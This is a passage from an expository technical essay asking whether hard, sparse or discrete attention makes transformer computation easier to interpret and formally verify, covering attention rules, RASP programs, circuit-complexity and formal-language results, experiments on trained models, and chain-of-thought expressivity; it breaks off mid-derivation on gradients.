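# Would hard or discrete attention make a transformer's reasoning easier to read and to verify?

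## Attention, its discrete variants, and what "legible" and "verifiable" mean

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, usually text, and nearly all current language models are transformers. Its distinctive part is attention, which moves information from one position in the sequence to another. In a standard transformer, each position receives a blend of information from all the positions visible to it, in continuously varying proportions. This blending makes the network's internal steps hard to trace and to reason about formally, so some researchers have studied versions in which attention selects one position, a few, or none. Whether these versions are easier to understand or to prove things about depends on what the selection removes from the computation.

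### How a transformer computes

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on it keeps one running vector per position. Layers do not overwrite this vector. Each layer computes an update and adds it on, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the original embedding plus everything that attention and feed-forward layers have added since:

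$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{FeedForward}_k\right)$$

The sum is useful to anyone trying to read the model, because it splits the final state into contributions from separate components. (Real models also rescale the vectors between layers, so the split is only approximately this clean.)

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0,x)$, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only attention moves anything between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices, which turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. A further rule converts the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$,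 and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

$d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

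### From scores to weights

Soft and discrete attention differ only in the rule that turns scores into weights. For example, a single query might have four visible positions with scores $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0.5,\ -1)$.

The standard rule, softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

This gives about 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03. An exponential is always positive, so softmax never produces an exact zero, as *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) notes when comparing it with sparser rules. This kind of attention is called soft attention.

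Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, define it through the set $M$ of positions that share the maximum. Ties go to the left or to the right by a fixed convention:

$$\alpha_j = 1 \text{ if } j = \min M \text{ (or } \max M\text{)}, \qquad \alpha_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Average-hard attention instead shares the weight equally among the tied positions, so $\alpha_j = 1/|M|$ for every $j$ in $M$. In the example, both rules give weights of 1, 0, 0, 0. If the second score were also 2, average-hard attention would give one half to each of the first two positions, and unique-hard attention would pick one of them. This difference changes what a model can compute. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) recounts that averaging lets a transformer tell whether a string has an odd number of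 1s, which unique-hard attention cannot do.

If we divide all the scores by a "temperature" $T$, softmax attention approaches average-hard attention as $T$ goes to zero. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) defines average-hard attention this way. In the example, the first position already has a weight of 0.993 at $T = 0.1$. An ordinary transformer whose scores are far apart therefore comes close to hard attention without any change to its design, though its weights never reach zero.

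Two further rules keep several positions and drop the rest. Top-$k$ attention applies softmax to the $k$ highest scores only. If $T_k$ is the set of those positions, then

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \in T_k} e^{s_m}} \text{ for } j \in T_k, \qquad \alpha_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $k=2$ the weights are 0.62, 0.38, 0 and 0. The designer has to fix $k$ in advance. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) treat this as a drawback because every query gets the same number of positions, even though some heads may need none in some contexts.

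Sparsemax lets the scores determine how many positions survive. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and cuts off whatever falls below zero:

$$\alpha_j = \max(0,\ s_j - \tau), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ such that the weights sum to } 1$$

The procedure in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) sorts the scores and finds the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ scores, where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. In the example, $k=2$ meets this condition, since $1 + 2 \times 1.5 = 4$ is more than 3.5, but $k=3$ does not, since 2.5 is less than 4. The threshold is then $(3.5-1)/2 = 1.25$, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes sparsemax in geometric terms, as projecting the scores onto the nearest valid set of weights.

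| Rule | Weights for scores (2, 1.5, 0.5, −1) | Values a reader can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53, 0.32, 0.12, 0.03 | none |
| Top-2 | 0.62, 0.38, 0, 0 | positions 3 and 4 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | positions 3 and 4 |
| Unique-hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 | positions 2, 3 and 4 |
| Average-hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 | positions 2, 3 and 4 |

Sparse attention is any rule that sets most weights to exactly zero but can give continuous weights to several positions. Discrete attention is the umbrella term for rules that choose positions on an all-or-nothing basis.

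The softmax weight of 0.03 can't safely be treated as zero too, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and those vectors differ in length. The first and fourth scores are 3 apart, so their weights differ by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, and a value vector twenty times as long at position 4 would contribute as much as the one at position 1. A weight of exactly zero would remove that contribution however long the vector is. Draye and colleagues point out that penalising large softmax weights during training does not solve this problem, because the small weights that remain still let information through.

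The zero weight blocks less than it may seem to, though. Position 3 still has a score, computed from its key, that can affect the weights. If that score rose above 1.25, sparsemax would give the position some weight, and if it rose above 2, unique-hard attention would give it all the weight. Below the relevant threshold, changes in the score have no effect, while under softmax any change in one score shifts all four weights. The zero also applies to only one head in one layer. Information about the fourth token may have reached position 1 in an earlier layer and travel onward from there.

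### Select and aggregate

When a head picks positions outright, a line of code can describe what it does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language on this principle and named it RASP, for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its `select` operation applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and returns a matrix of trues and falses. Its `aggregate` operation takes such a matrix and a sequence, and at each position averages the entries that the matrix marks as true. Their program for reversing a word, with one intermediate step on a line of its own, is:

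```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", `indices` is [0, 1, 2] and `opposite` is [2, 1, 0]. Each row of `flip` therefore has one true entry, in column 3 for row 1, column 2 for row 2, and column 1 for row 3. Aggregating the letters with `flip` gives "yeh". When a row selects several entries, aggregation averages them. In an example from *Tracr* (2023), a row that selects the first two entries of [10, 20, 30] yields 15, and a row that selects nothing yields 0.

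Nearly every part of the language corresponds to a part of the transformer. Each `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head, arithmetic within a position to a feed-forward layer, and the intermediate sequences to the contents of the residual stream. A `select` that marks at least one position amounts to average-hard attention, because the selected positions share the weight equally.

### Circuits, superposition and faithfulness

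The person who writes a RASP program knows what it is for, but the reader of a trained model has only the weights and must work backwards from them. Much of that work is looking for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe it as a subgraph whose nodes are heads, feed-forward layers or smaller units, and whose edges are the flow of information between them.

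The smaller units are hard to interpret. A feature is a pattern in the model's vectors that corresponds to some concept, and a model seems to store more features than its vectors have dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, features lie along overlapping directions and single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. For instance, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but a full-strength signal on one then registers as −0.5 on each of the others. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the model has enough dimensions for every feature.

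An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. The reversal task shows that an explanation can predict a model's outputs without being faithful. Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this task, and the best reached 99.99% accuracy. Its second-layer head matched the program's `flip`. The program also needs a first-layer head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole input to compute the length, but the trained model's first-layer head favoured the last position. The program therefore misdescribes one of the model's two heads, even though it gets almost every output right.

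Researchers usually test the faithfulness of an explanation by ablation. They delete or overwrite the parts of the model outside the circuit it proposes, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. The circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Legible without verifiable, and the reverse

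A model is legible if a person can follow its steps and use them to predict what it will do on new inputs. It is verifiable if someone can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated domain, not just the inputs they have tested. Some models are both, but neither property implies the other.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives a program that accepts only strings that count in binary from 0000 to 1111. It is written in a Boolean version of RASP that has the same expressive power as unique-hard attention. In these strings, each number is followed by a letter and a # sign, and a short list of rules specifies which letters may follow one another. The program's central steps are easy to follow. At each #, it attends to the nearest earlier # and checks that the four-digit number before that # is one less than the current number.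 At each letter, it attends to the nearest earlier letter and checks that the rules allow the pair. Anyone who understands these steps can predict whether the program will accept a new string.

The shortest string the program accepts has 96 symbols. With a 40-digit counter, the program grows only modestly, but the shortest accepted string has more than a trillion numbers in it. The paper then stacks many such counts, with rules that also hold between rows, so that deciding whether the program accepts any string at all becomes a tiling puzzle of exponential width. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard transformers, as is deciding whether two such transformers always agree. This places both among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. These are worst-case results about the whole class, and a particular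 model may be much easier to analyze. Each step in the construction is a lookup that a student could do by hand, but that doesn't make the general question easier to answer.

For the reverse case, take a small softmax transformer from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and one way to prove how accurate the model is consists in running it on all of them. Across 151 trained models this gave an average accuracy of 0.9992, exact and certain, for some $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per model. The proof treats the model as a black box. Someone who has checked every line of it knows nothing about how the model finds the maximum, and has no basis for predicting what a similar model would do with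 five numbers, where there are 64 times as many inputs to run. Nor did the proof need discrete attention, only a small enough domain. (The same paper also uses an understanding of the model to find much shorter proofs, which is one reason to hope that legibility can pay for verification.)

### What discrete choices would buy, and a first doubt

The worked example shows part of the case for discrete attention. Exact zeros remove paths, so the reader has fewer to examine. Unique-hard attention removes the most. *Transformers with unique-hard attention*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2024, considers models with one head per layer and no position vectors. In these models, each vector depends on at most two vectors from the layer below, the one at the same position and the one that attention selected. After $\ell$ layers, it carries content from at most $2^\ell$ tokens, however long the input.

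The model can therefore produce only finitely many different vectors, at most $|\Sigma|^{2^\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ for a vocabulary of $|\Sigma|$ symbols. With two symbols and three layers, that is 256. The values become symbolic in the sense that one could name each vector and replace the arithmetic with a lookup table, which is essentially how the notes translate such a transformer into a formula of logic. Soft attention does not generally limit the model to finitely many vectors, and neither does average-hard attention, which can compute the fraction of a's in its input and so produces new values as inputs get longer.

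It is less clear how much of this would carry over to a language model. In a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each vector could depend on thirteen from the layer below. The bound on contributing tokens would then be $13^{12}$, about 23 trillion, which is far more tokens than the model can read and so rules none of them out. Legibility would improve only if the heads in practice selected few positions, and mostly the same ones, which would have to be tested by experiment.

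However few positions a head selects, its attention weights show where information came from, but not what the head carried from there or what the model did with it afterwards. McCormick (2025), drawing on earlier work on transformer circuits, separates a head into two largely independent processes: queries and keys determine the attention pattern, while the value and output matrices determine what an attended token contributes. Every rule in the table above changes only the first process. A weight of 1 on position 1 identifies the source, but the vector at that position may hold many features in superposition, and the weight doesn't show which of them the value matrix passes on. Even the reason for choosing that source can remain unclear. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from the problem that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends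 to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, propose one such tool, which explains attention patterns through the features on the query and key sides.

The model that finds the largest of four numbers shows how the two processes can diverge. Gross and colleagues found that its attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and that the value and output matrices copy whatever the head attends to. For numbers below about 7, however, the strongest output is not always the number itself. This fault matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of cases, so it barely affects the accuracy figure. It does not show in the attention pattern, because the largest number still receives the most weight. Replacing softmax with unique-hard attention would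 not reveal it either, since that would only change the weight to 1.

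## What a hard-attention transformer can and cannot compute

Attention weights of exactly zero leave a reader fewer paths to examine, but they may also prevent a model from doing computations it needs. Theorists study this limitation by treating a transformer as a recogniser, which reads a string and accepts or rejects it based on a final vector. A language here is any set of strings, and a model recognises a language if it accepts exactly those strings. Two languages of 0s and 1s come up repeatedly. Parity contains the strings with an odd number of 1s, and majority contains those in which at least half the symbols are 1s.

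To compute a function, a single model with a fixed number of layers and heads has to give the right answer at every input length. Without that condition the question would be trivial, since a large enough network can memorise the answer for every string of length 10. A proof that some kind of attention cannot compute parity means that every such model fails on sufficiently long inputs, but it does not show how long those inputs are.

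### Circuits that cannot count

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that everything a transformer with unique-hard attention and no mask can recognise is in AC0. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where the AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. As the input grows, the depth of the circuit stays constant and the number of gates grows at most polynomially.

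The translation into circuits works because each vector depends on a bounded number of tokens, as the previous section showed. With position vectors, the number of possible vectors grows with the input length $n$, but only polynomially. Roughly $\log n$ bits are therefore enough to label each vector, and a circuit of polynomial size can compute any function of so few bits. To find where a head attends, the circuit checks every position in parallel and keeps the one that no other position outscores. The theorem holds for any position vectors and for any function in place of the feed-forward layers.

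Circuit theorists showed in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity or majority, so unmasked unique-hard attention cannot either. This attention model is somewhat weaker than AC0 circuits. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model cannot separate strings with at least two-thirds 1s from strings with at most one-third 1s, which AC0 circuits can do.

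An earlier proof, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), makes it easier to see what goes wrong. It shows that fixing a small share of the input bits can determine where every head attends. For example, if a head scores 1s highest and breaks ties to the left, setting the first bit to 1 makes the head attend there whatever the other bits are.

In general, the scores a head assigns depend on the vector at its own position, and different heads give higher scores to different symbols. For each head and each possible value of that vector, Hahn therefore ranks all positions by the highest score they could reach. If one of the top $k$ positions is fixed to the bit that gives it its highest score, the head cannot attend to any position further down the ranking. Hahn then fixes a random share of the bits. The chance that this fails to restrict a given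 head to its top $k$ positions shrinks exponentially with $k$, and most heads depend on different bits. The Lovász local lemma, a result from probability theory, therefore guarantees that for a large enough $k$, some choice of fixed bits restricts every head in the layer in this way.

After this step, each first-layer vector depends on a bounded number of free bits. Hahn absorbs the layer into the input and repeats the argument for the next one. At the end, 90% of the input (or any other share below 100%) is still free, but the output depends on at most $c$ free bits. The bound $c$ does not grow with $n$. Flipping a free bit outside those $c$ changes the parity of the string but not the output.

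By the same argument, a hard-attention transformer cannot check whether brackets balance when they can nest to any depth. It can check whether a string consists only of 1s, because a single 0 makes the string fail and one head can search for it. Hahn assumes nothing about the feed-forward layers or the precision of the numbers, so a wider or more precise network would not help.

### Star-free languages, as formulas and as programs

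*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) exactly describes what a class of models with the kind of mask used in text generation can compute. These models use unique-hard attention, no position vectors, and a strict mask, under which a position cannot attend to itself. Only the mask gives the model information about the order of the symbols.

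The star-free languages are those built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement. The name refers to the missing operation, the star, which means "repeat any number of times". Some languages usually written with a star are still star-free. For example, the strings $(ab)^*$, that is $ab$, $abab$ and so on, are exactly those that do not start with $b$ or end with $a$, and contain neither $aa$ nor $bb$. But $(aa)^*$, the strings of $a$'s of even length, is not star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo two.

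Linear temporal logic describes the same class. Its formulas are true or false at each position of a string. The basic formula $Q_a$ is true wherever the symbol is $a$, and "and", "or" and "not" combine formulas. Two operators connect positions. The formula $\varphi\ \mathbf{since}\ \psi$ is true at position $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ is true at every position strictly in between. The operator $\mathbf{until}$ is defined the same way for later positions. A string belongs to a formula's language if the formula is true at the string's last position.

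Two special cases of $\mathbf{since}$ are enough for $(ab)^*$. Writing 0 for "false" and 1 for "true", $0\ \mathbf{since}\ \psi$ means that $\psi$ was true at the position just before, since nothing may lie in between. $1\ \mathbf{since}\ \psi$ means that $\psi$ was true somewhere earlier. If $E$ marks an error, which is an $a$ right after an $a$ or a $b$ without an $a$ right before it, then the non-empty strings of $(ab)^*$ are those that satisfy $\varphi$:

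$$E = \big(Q_a \wedge (0\ \mathbf{since}\ Q_a)\big) \vee \big(Q_b \wedge \neg(0\ \mathbf{since}\ Q_a)\big)$$

$$\varphi = Q_b \wedge \neg E \wedge \neg(1\ \mathbf{since}\ E)$$

Yang and colleagues prove the equivalence by way of Boolean RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. Its attention operation ▶ finds the rightmost position $j$ that meets the two conditions in square brackets, a mask and a test. It returns the value written after the brackets, or the default after the colon if no position qualifies. The same language as a program is:

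```
P(i) := ▶j [ j < i, 1 ]     Q_a(j) : 0      (previous symbol is a)
E(i) := (Q_a(i) and P(i)) or (Q_b(i) and not P(i))
F(i) := ▶j [ j < i, E(j) ]  1 : 0           (an error occurred earlier)
Y(i) := Q_b(i) and not E(i) and not F(i)
```

On the string $aabab$, the program computes these values and rejects, because Y is 0 at the last position:

| | a | a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
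| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lines for P and F each become an attention layer, and feed-forward layers compute E and Y. Yang and colleagues also prove that the translation works in reverse, which matters more for legibility. Any transformer of this kind, including a trained one, has an equivalent Boolean RASP program because its vectors take only finitely many values.

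Even when a program exists, it may be too long to read. For a transformer with three layers, one head per layer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound in the previous section allows up to $50{,}000^8$ different vectors, about $4 \times 10^{37}$. A trained model may use very few of these, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A designer can't always keep the program small by using few layers, because for every $k$ some language needs $k+1$ layers. An example is the set of strings of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that contain $k+1$ $a$'s in a row once the $c$'s are deleted.

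The exact match with star-free languages also depends on the design. Standard transformers let a position attend to itself. Without position vectors, such a model can't tell a symbol from an immediate repetition of it, so it can no longer recognise $(ab)^*$. Position vectors add power. With sine and cosine waves of rational frequency, a variant of the original transformer's scheme, the model recognises exactly the regular languages (those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) in AC0. These include $(aa)^*$ but not parity.

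### What averaging adds

Average-hard attention computes majority with one head. If all positions tie for the highest score, and the value is 1 at each 1 and 0 at each 0, the head outputs the fraction of 1s in the string. A feed-forward layer then compares that fraction with one half.

Counting is also enough to compute parity, though it takes more steps. The number of 1s is even exactly when some position has as many 1s before it as from it onwards. In 101, the third position has one 1 before it and one from it onwards, so the number of 1s is even. In 111, the counts at the three positions are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, and 2 and 1. They never match, so the number of 1s is odd. Barceló and colleagues show that average-hard attention can evaluate a temporal logic with counting, which can express both parity and majority.

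The corresponding class of circuits is TC0, which adds gates that output 1 when more than a given number of their inputs are 1. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) traces how TC0 became the standard upper limit. Merrill and colleagues first showed that transformers with average-hard attention fall within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed the same for softmax attention with numbers of about $\log n$ bits, roughly what it takes to store a count up to $n$. Like the AC0 result, this is only an upper limit, and theorists do not expect transformers to compute everything in TC0.

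### Ties, precision, and whether hard attention is weaker

So far, soft attention seems able to compute strictly more than hard attention. But this depends on the direction in which ties break and the number of bits available, and both assumptions are easy to overlook.

In the program for $(ab)^*$, the line for P reads the previous symbol by letting all earlier positions tie and taking the rightmost. With ties broken to the left, the same line would always return the first symbol of the string. *Unique Hard Attention* proves that no other program avoids this limitation, so under a strict future mask leftmost attention is strictly weaker than rightmost attention. Rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention in two steps. It first marks every position that has a match before it, then attends to the unmarked match, which must be the first.

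When attention breaks ties in favour of the leftmost position, the model recognises exactly the languages definable in a temporal logic whose only operator for moving between positions is "at some earlier position". The same paper shows that these are also the languages recognised by machines that never return to a state once they have left it. The natural machine for $(ab)^*$ alternates between two states, and no machine of the restricted kind recognises the same language, so a leftmost model cannot recognise it either.

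The paper then combines this with a 2025 result by Li and Cotterell. Soft attention with a fixed number of bits, a strict future mask and no position vectors has exactly the power of the leftmost model, and so does average-hard attention. One reason is that a fixed number of bits prevents counting over long inputs, because an even average over $n$ positions gives each a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough. Under these assumptions, rightmost-hard attention is stronger than soft attention, since it recognises $(ab)^*$ and soft attention does not.

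| Attention | Mask and position vectors | Precision | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | no mask, any position vectors | any | some of AC0; not parity or majority |
| Unique-hard, ties to the right | strict future mask, no position vectors | any | exactly the star-free languages |
| Unique-hard, ties to the left | strict future mask, no position vectors | any | a strict subset of the star-free languages |
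| Softmax or average-hard | strict future mask, no position vectors | fixed | the same strict subset |
| Softmax or average-hard | mask optional, position vectors that are easy to compute | about $\log n$ bits | within TC0; majority included |

At the lengths people use, the last row may describe real models better than the fourth. Real models compute with a fixed number of bits, which seems to fit the fourth row, but their inputs also have a maximum length, and sixteen or thirty-two bits can represent useful averages over thousands of tokens. Real models also have position vectors or some substitute. *Unique Hard Attention* suggests that transformers struggle with a task that asks for the latest stored symbol because soft attention is weak at finding the most recent match. It adds that position schemes which favour recent tokens may succeed partly because they compensate for this weakness.

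### How soft attention can imitate hard attention

In September 2025, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) still listed as open the question of whether soft attention at higher precision can do everything that unique-hard attention does. Making the scores far apart might seem sufficient, but another of Hahn's results shows why the question is difficult. For an input of length $n$, changing one symbol before the last changes a soft-attention model's final vector by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, whereas in a hard-attention model the same change can redirect a head and completely change the output, however long the input is.

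*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hahn's bound rests on several assumptions, and that any simulation with a fixed gap between "accept" and "reject" must drop one of them. The paper's constructions drop either the fixed softmax temperature or the limit on the size of the position vectors.

For instance, suppose a head should attend to the rightmost marked position in an input of $n = 1{,}000$ symbols. Let $m_j$ be 1 at marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and give position $j$ the score

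$$s_j = 6\left(m_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right)$$

The second term breaks ties to the right, but the scores of two neighbouring marked positions differ by only 0.003, so ordinary softmax would spread its weight over hundreds of positions. If the temperature is $1/n$, the difference becomes 3. Each marked position then receives about 20 times the weight of a marked neighbour to its left, and the rightmost one gets at least 95% of the total. Unmarked positions get practically nothing, because the marker adds more to the score than the largest possible tie-breaking term.

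The head's output is now close to 0 or 1, so a feed-forward layer can round it by mapping everything below one quarter to 0 and everything above three quarters to 1. No error then passes to the next layer. The model can get the same effect without a change in temperature if its position vectors include $n$, because it can then multiply the queries by $n$.

With these additions, soft attention can simulate every masked unique-hard transformer. In general, it can only approximate average-hard attention, because the hard model's values need not come from a finite set to which the soft model's values could be rounded. How low the temperature must be depends on the gap between the best score and the next best, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

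Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, conclude from simulations of this kind that theorists can concentrate on softmax. For a designer, the results mean that switching from soft to hard attention does not let a model compute anything new if the soft model has enough precision and one of these additions. Any benefit would have to come from the exact zeros. But a trained softmax model does not automatically behave like the construction, since nothing forces its attention scores to be well separated or its feed-forward layers to perform rounding.

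### Seven theories against trained models

All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checks seven theories against what trained softmax models do. Three are the star-free, AC0 and TC0 classes above. A fourth, C-RASP, describes programs that move information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet a condition. Two others limit how much information can pass between parts of the input. The last, sensitivity, concerns training and classes a task as hard if flipping one input bit tends to change the answer.

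The tasks included parity, majority, looking up a symbol by its position, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets, and finding paths in graphs. For each task, the researchers derived a prediction of "easy" or "hard" from every applicable theory, proving new results where the literature had none. They then ran three kinds of experiment, counting a model as having solved a task at a given size if it reached 90% accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0%.

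- For learning at a fixed length, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if any of five runs solved it at size 256.
- For length generalisation, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position scheme, with five runs each.
- For pretrained language models, they gave five models three solved examples and a new problem of size up to 128, with reasoning switched off.

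Small transformers of every size learned majority and generalised to inputs eight times longer than any in training, contrary to the star-free and AC0 theories of hard attention, which class the task as hard. A model restricted to unique-hard attention would lose this ability on long inputs. Majority represents any task that depends on how much of something the input contains. However, the pretrained models failed at majority on long inputs, so soft attention does not guarantee this ability.

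On parity, the same two theories correctly predicted failure, but probably for the wrong reason. The transformers failed even at length 8. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on a sample of those same examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five runs. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so the models could not fit them even after each had appeared hundreds of times in the training set. A theorem about arbitrarily long inputs cannot explain a failure at length 8, and TC0 circuits can compute parity. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to explaining the failure. Flipping any bit changes the parity, and earlier work by Hahn and Rofin showed that such functions correspond to narrow, isolated solutions that training rarely finds.

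The $k$-hop task tests retrieval, which hard attention does well. Starting from the last symbol, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same symbol and moves to the position right after it. It does this $k$ times and outputs the symbol it reaches. In the string $bdabca$, the first hop leads from the final $a$ to the $b$ after the earlier $a$, and the second leads from that $b$ to $d$.

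The task is easy for any fixed $k$ according to hard-attention theories, but hard according to C-RASP, which can count but cannot look things up by content. The one-hop results matched the hard-attention theories, since the small transformers learned the task at every size and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to size 256. With two hops they succeeded only at size 8, and with three they never did. A suitable model exists in each case, so training appears to be the obstacle to chaining lookups.

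C-RASP matched 16 of the 19 outcomes for learning at a fixed length, the star-free theory 15, AC0 12 and TC0 10. These totals are less informative than they seem, because a theory that called every task hard would have matched 11 of the 19. It would also have matched 15 of the 17 outcomes for pretrained models, where the best of the seven theories matched 12. The results on individual tasks are more informative and show that trained transformers both count and retrieve by content. Of these two abilities, unique-hard attention in a single pass provides only retrieval.

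### Written steps

A transformer can compute more if it may write intermediate tokens and read them back before it answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' task settings up to size 128. For hard attention, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that unique-hard models can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, if they can write a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time.

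*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine. The tokens record what the machine writes and how its read-write head moves along the tape. To find the symbol currently under the head, the model looks up the most recent token that records a write to that position. Hard attention does this kind of lookup well, and the tokens serve as the memory that the model lacks.

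Soft attention has similar power, as Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, though that question had been open for longer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts that models with about $\log n$ bits of precision and a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

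A transformer can compute parity in simple steps by writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. For the input 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and each new token depends only on the previous one and the next input bit. This takes one step per bit, and Amiri and colleagues prove that with unique-hard attention the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Their proof extends Hahn's by showing that if the model writes few tokens, fixing a few more input bits also determines every written token, so the answer no longer depends on the bits left free.

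They also trained ordinary transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the training text contained every running parity, or at least about every third one. Replacing the running parities with dots helped much less, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits. The content of the tokens therefore mattered, not only the extra computing time they provided.

The theorems about hard-attention models that write out their steps establish only that some sequence of tokens leads to the answer, so they show that such models can be powerful but not that their steps are easy to read. In Amiri and colleagues' definition, the tokens may come from any alphabet, even one that grows with the input, and they need not mean anything to a person. For example, a model could write its running parities in a code that swaps 0 and 1 at every third step, and undo the swap internally.

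The written steps may also have no effect on the answer. One head can decide whether all the bits of an input are 1s, so a model could write a line-by-line check and still take its answer from that head. For parity, the lower bound rules this out on long inputs, because a unique-hard model that ignored its own tokens could not answer correctly. But the bound doesn't establish what each token stands for. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene, for instance by flipping one written parity and checking whether all the later ones flip too.

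## Training a model whose attention makes discrete choices

A proof that some hard-attention transformer computes a function does not provide a way to find its weights. In practice, weights come from gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures the model's error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This works with softmax but not with a rule that picks the maximum.

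### Why picking the maximum gives no gradient

Suppose a head has the four scores from the first section, $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0.5,\ -1)$, but should attend to position 2. If the value is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the head's output equals the weight on position 2. Under unique-hard attention the weights are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the output is 0. Raising the second score to 1.9 leaves the output at 0, as does any small change to the other scores, so the derivative of the output with respect to every score is zero. The output jumps to 1 once the second score passes 2, and it has no derivative at the jump. The query and key matrices, which decide where the head looks, therefore get no gradient. The value matrix still gets one, so training adapts it to whichever positions the heads happened to select at the start.

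Under softmax every score has an effect:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \alpha_j)$$

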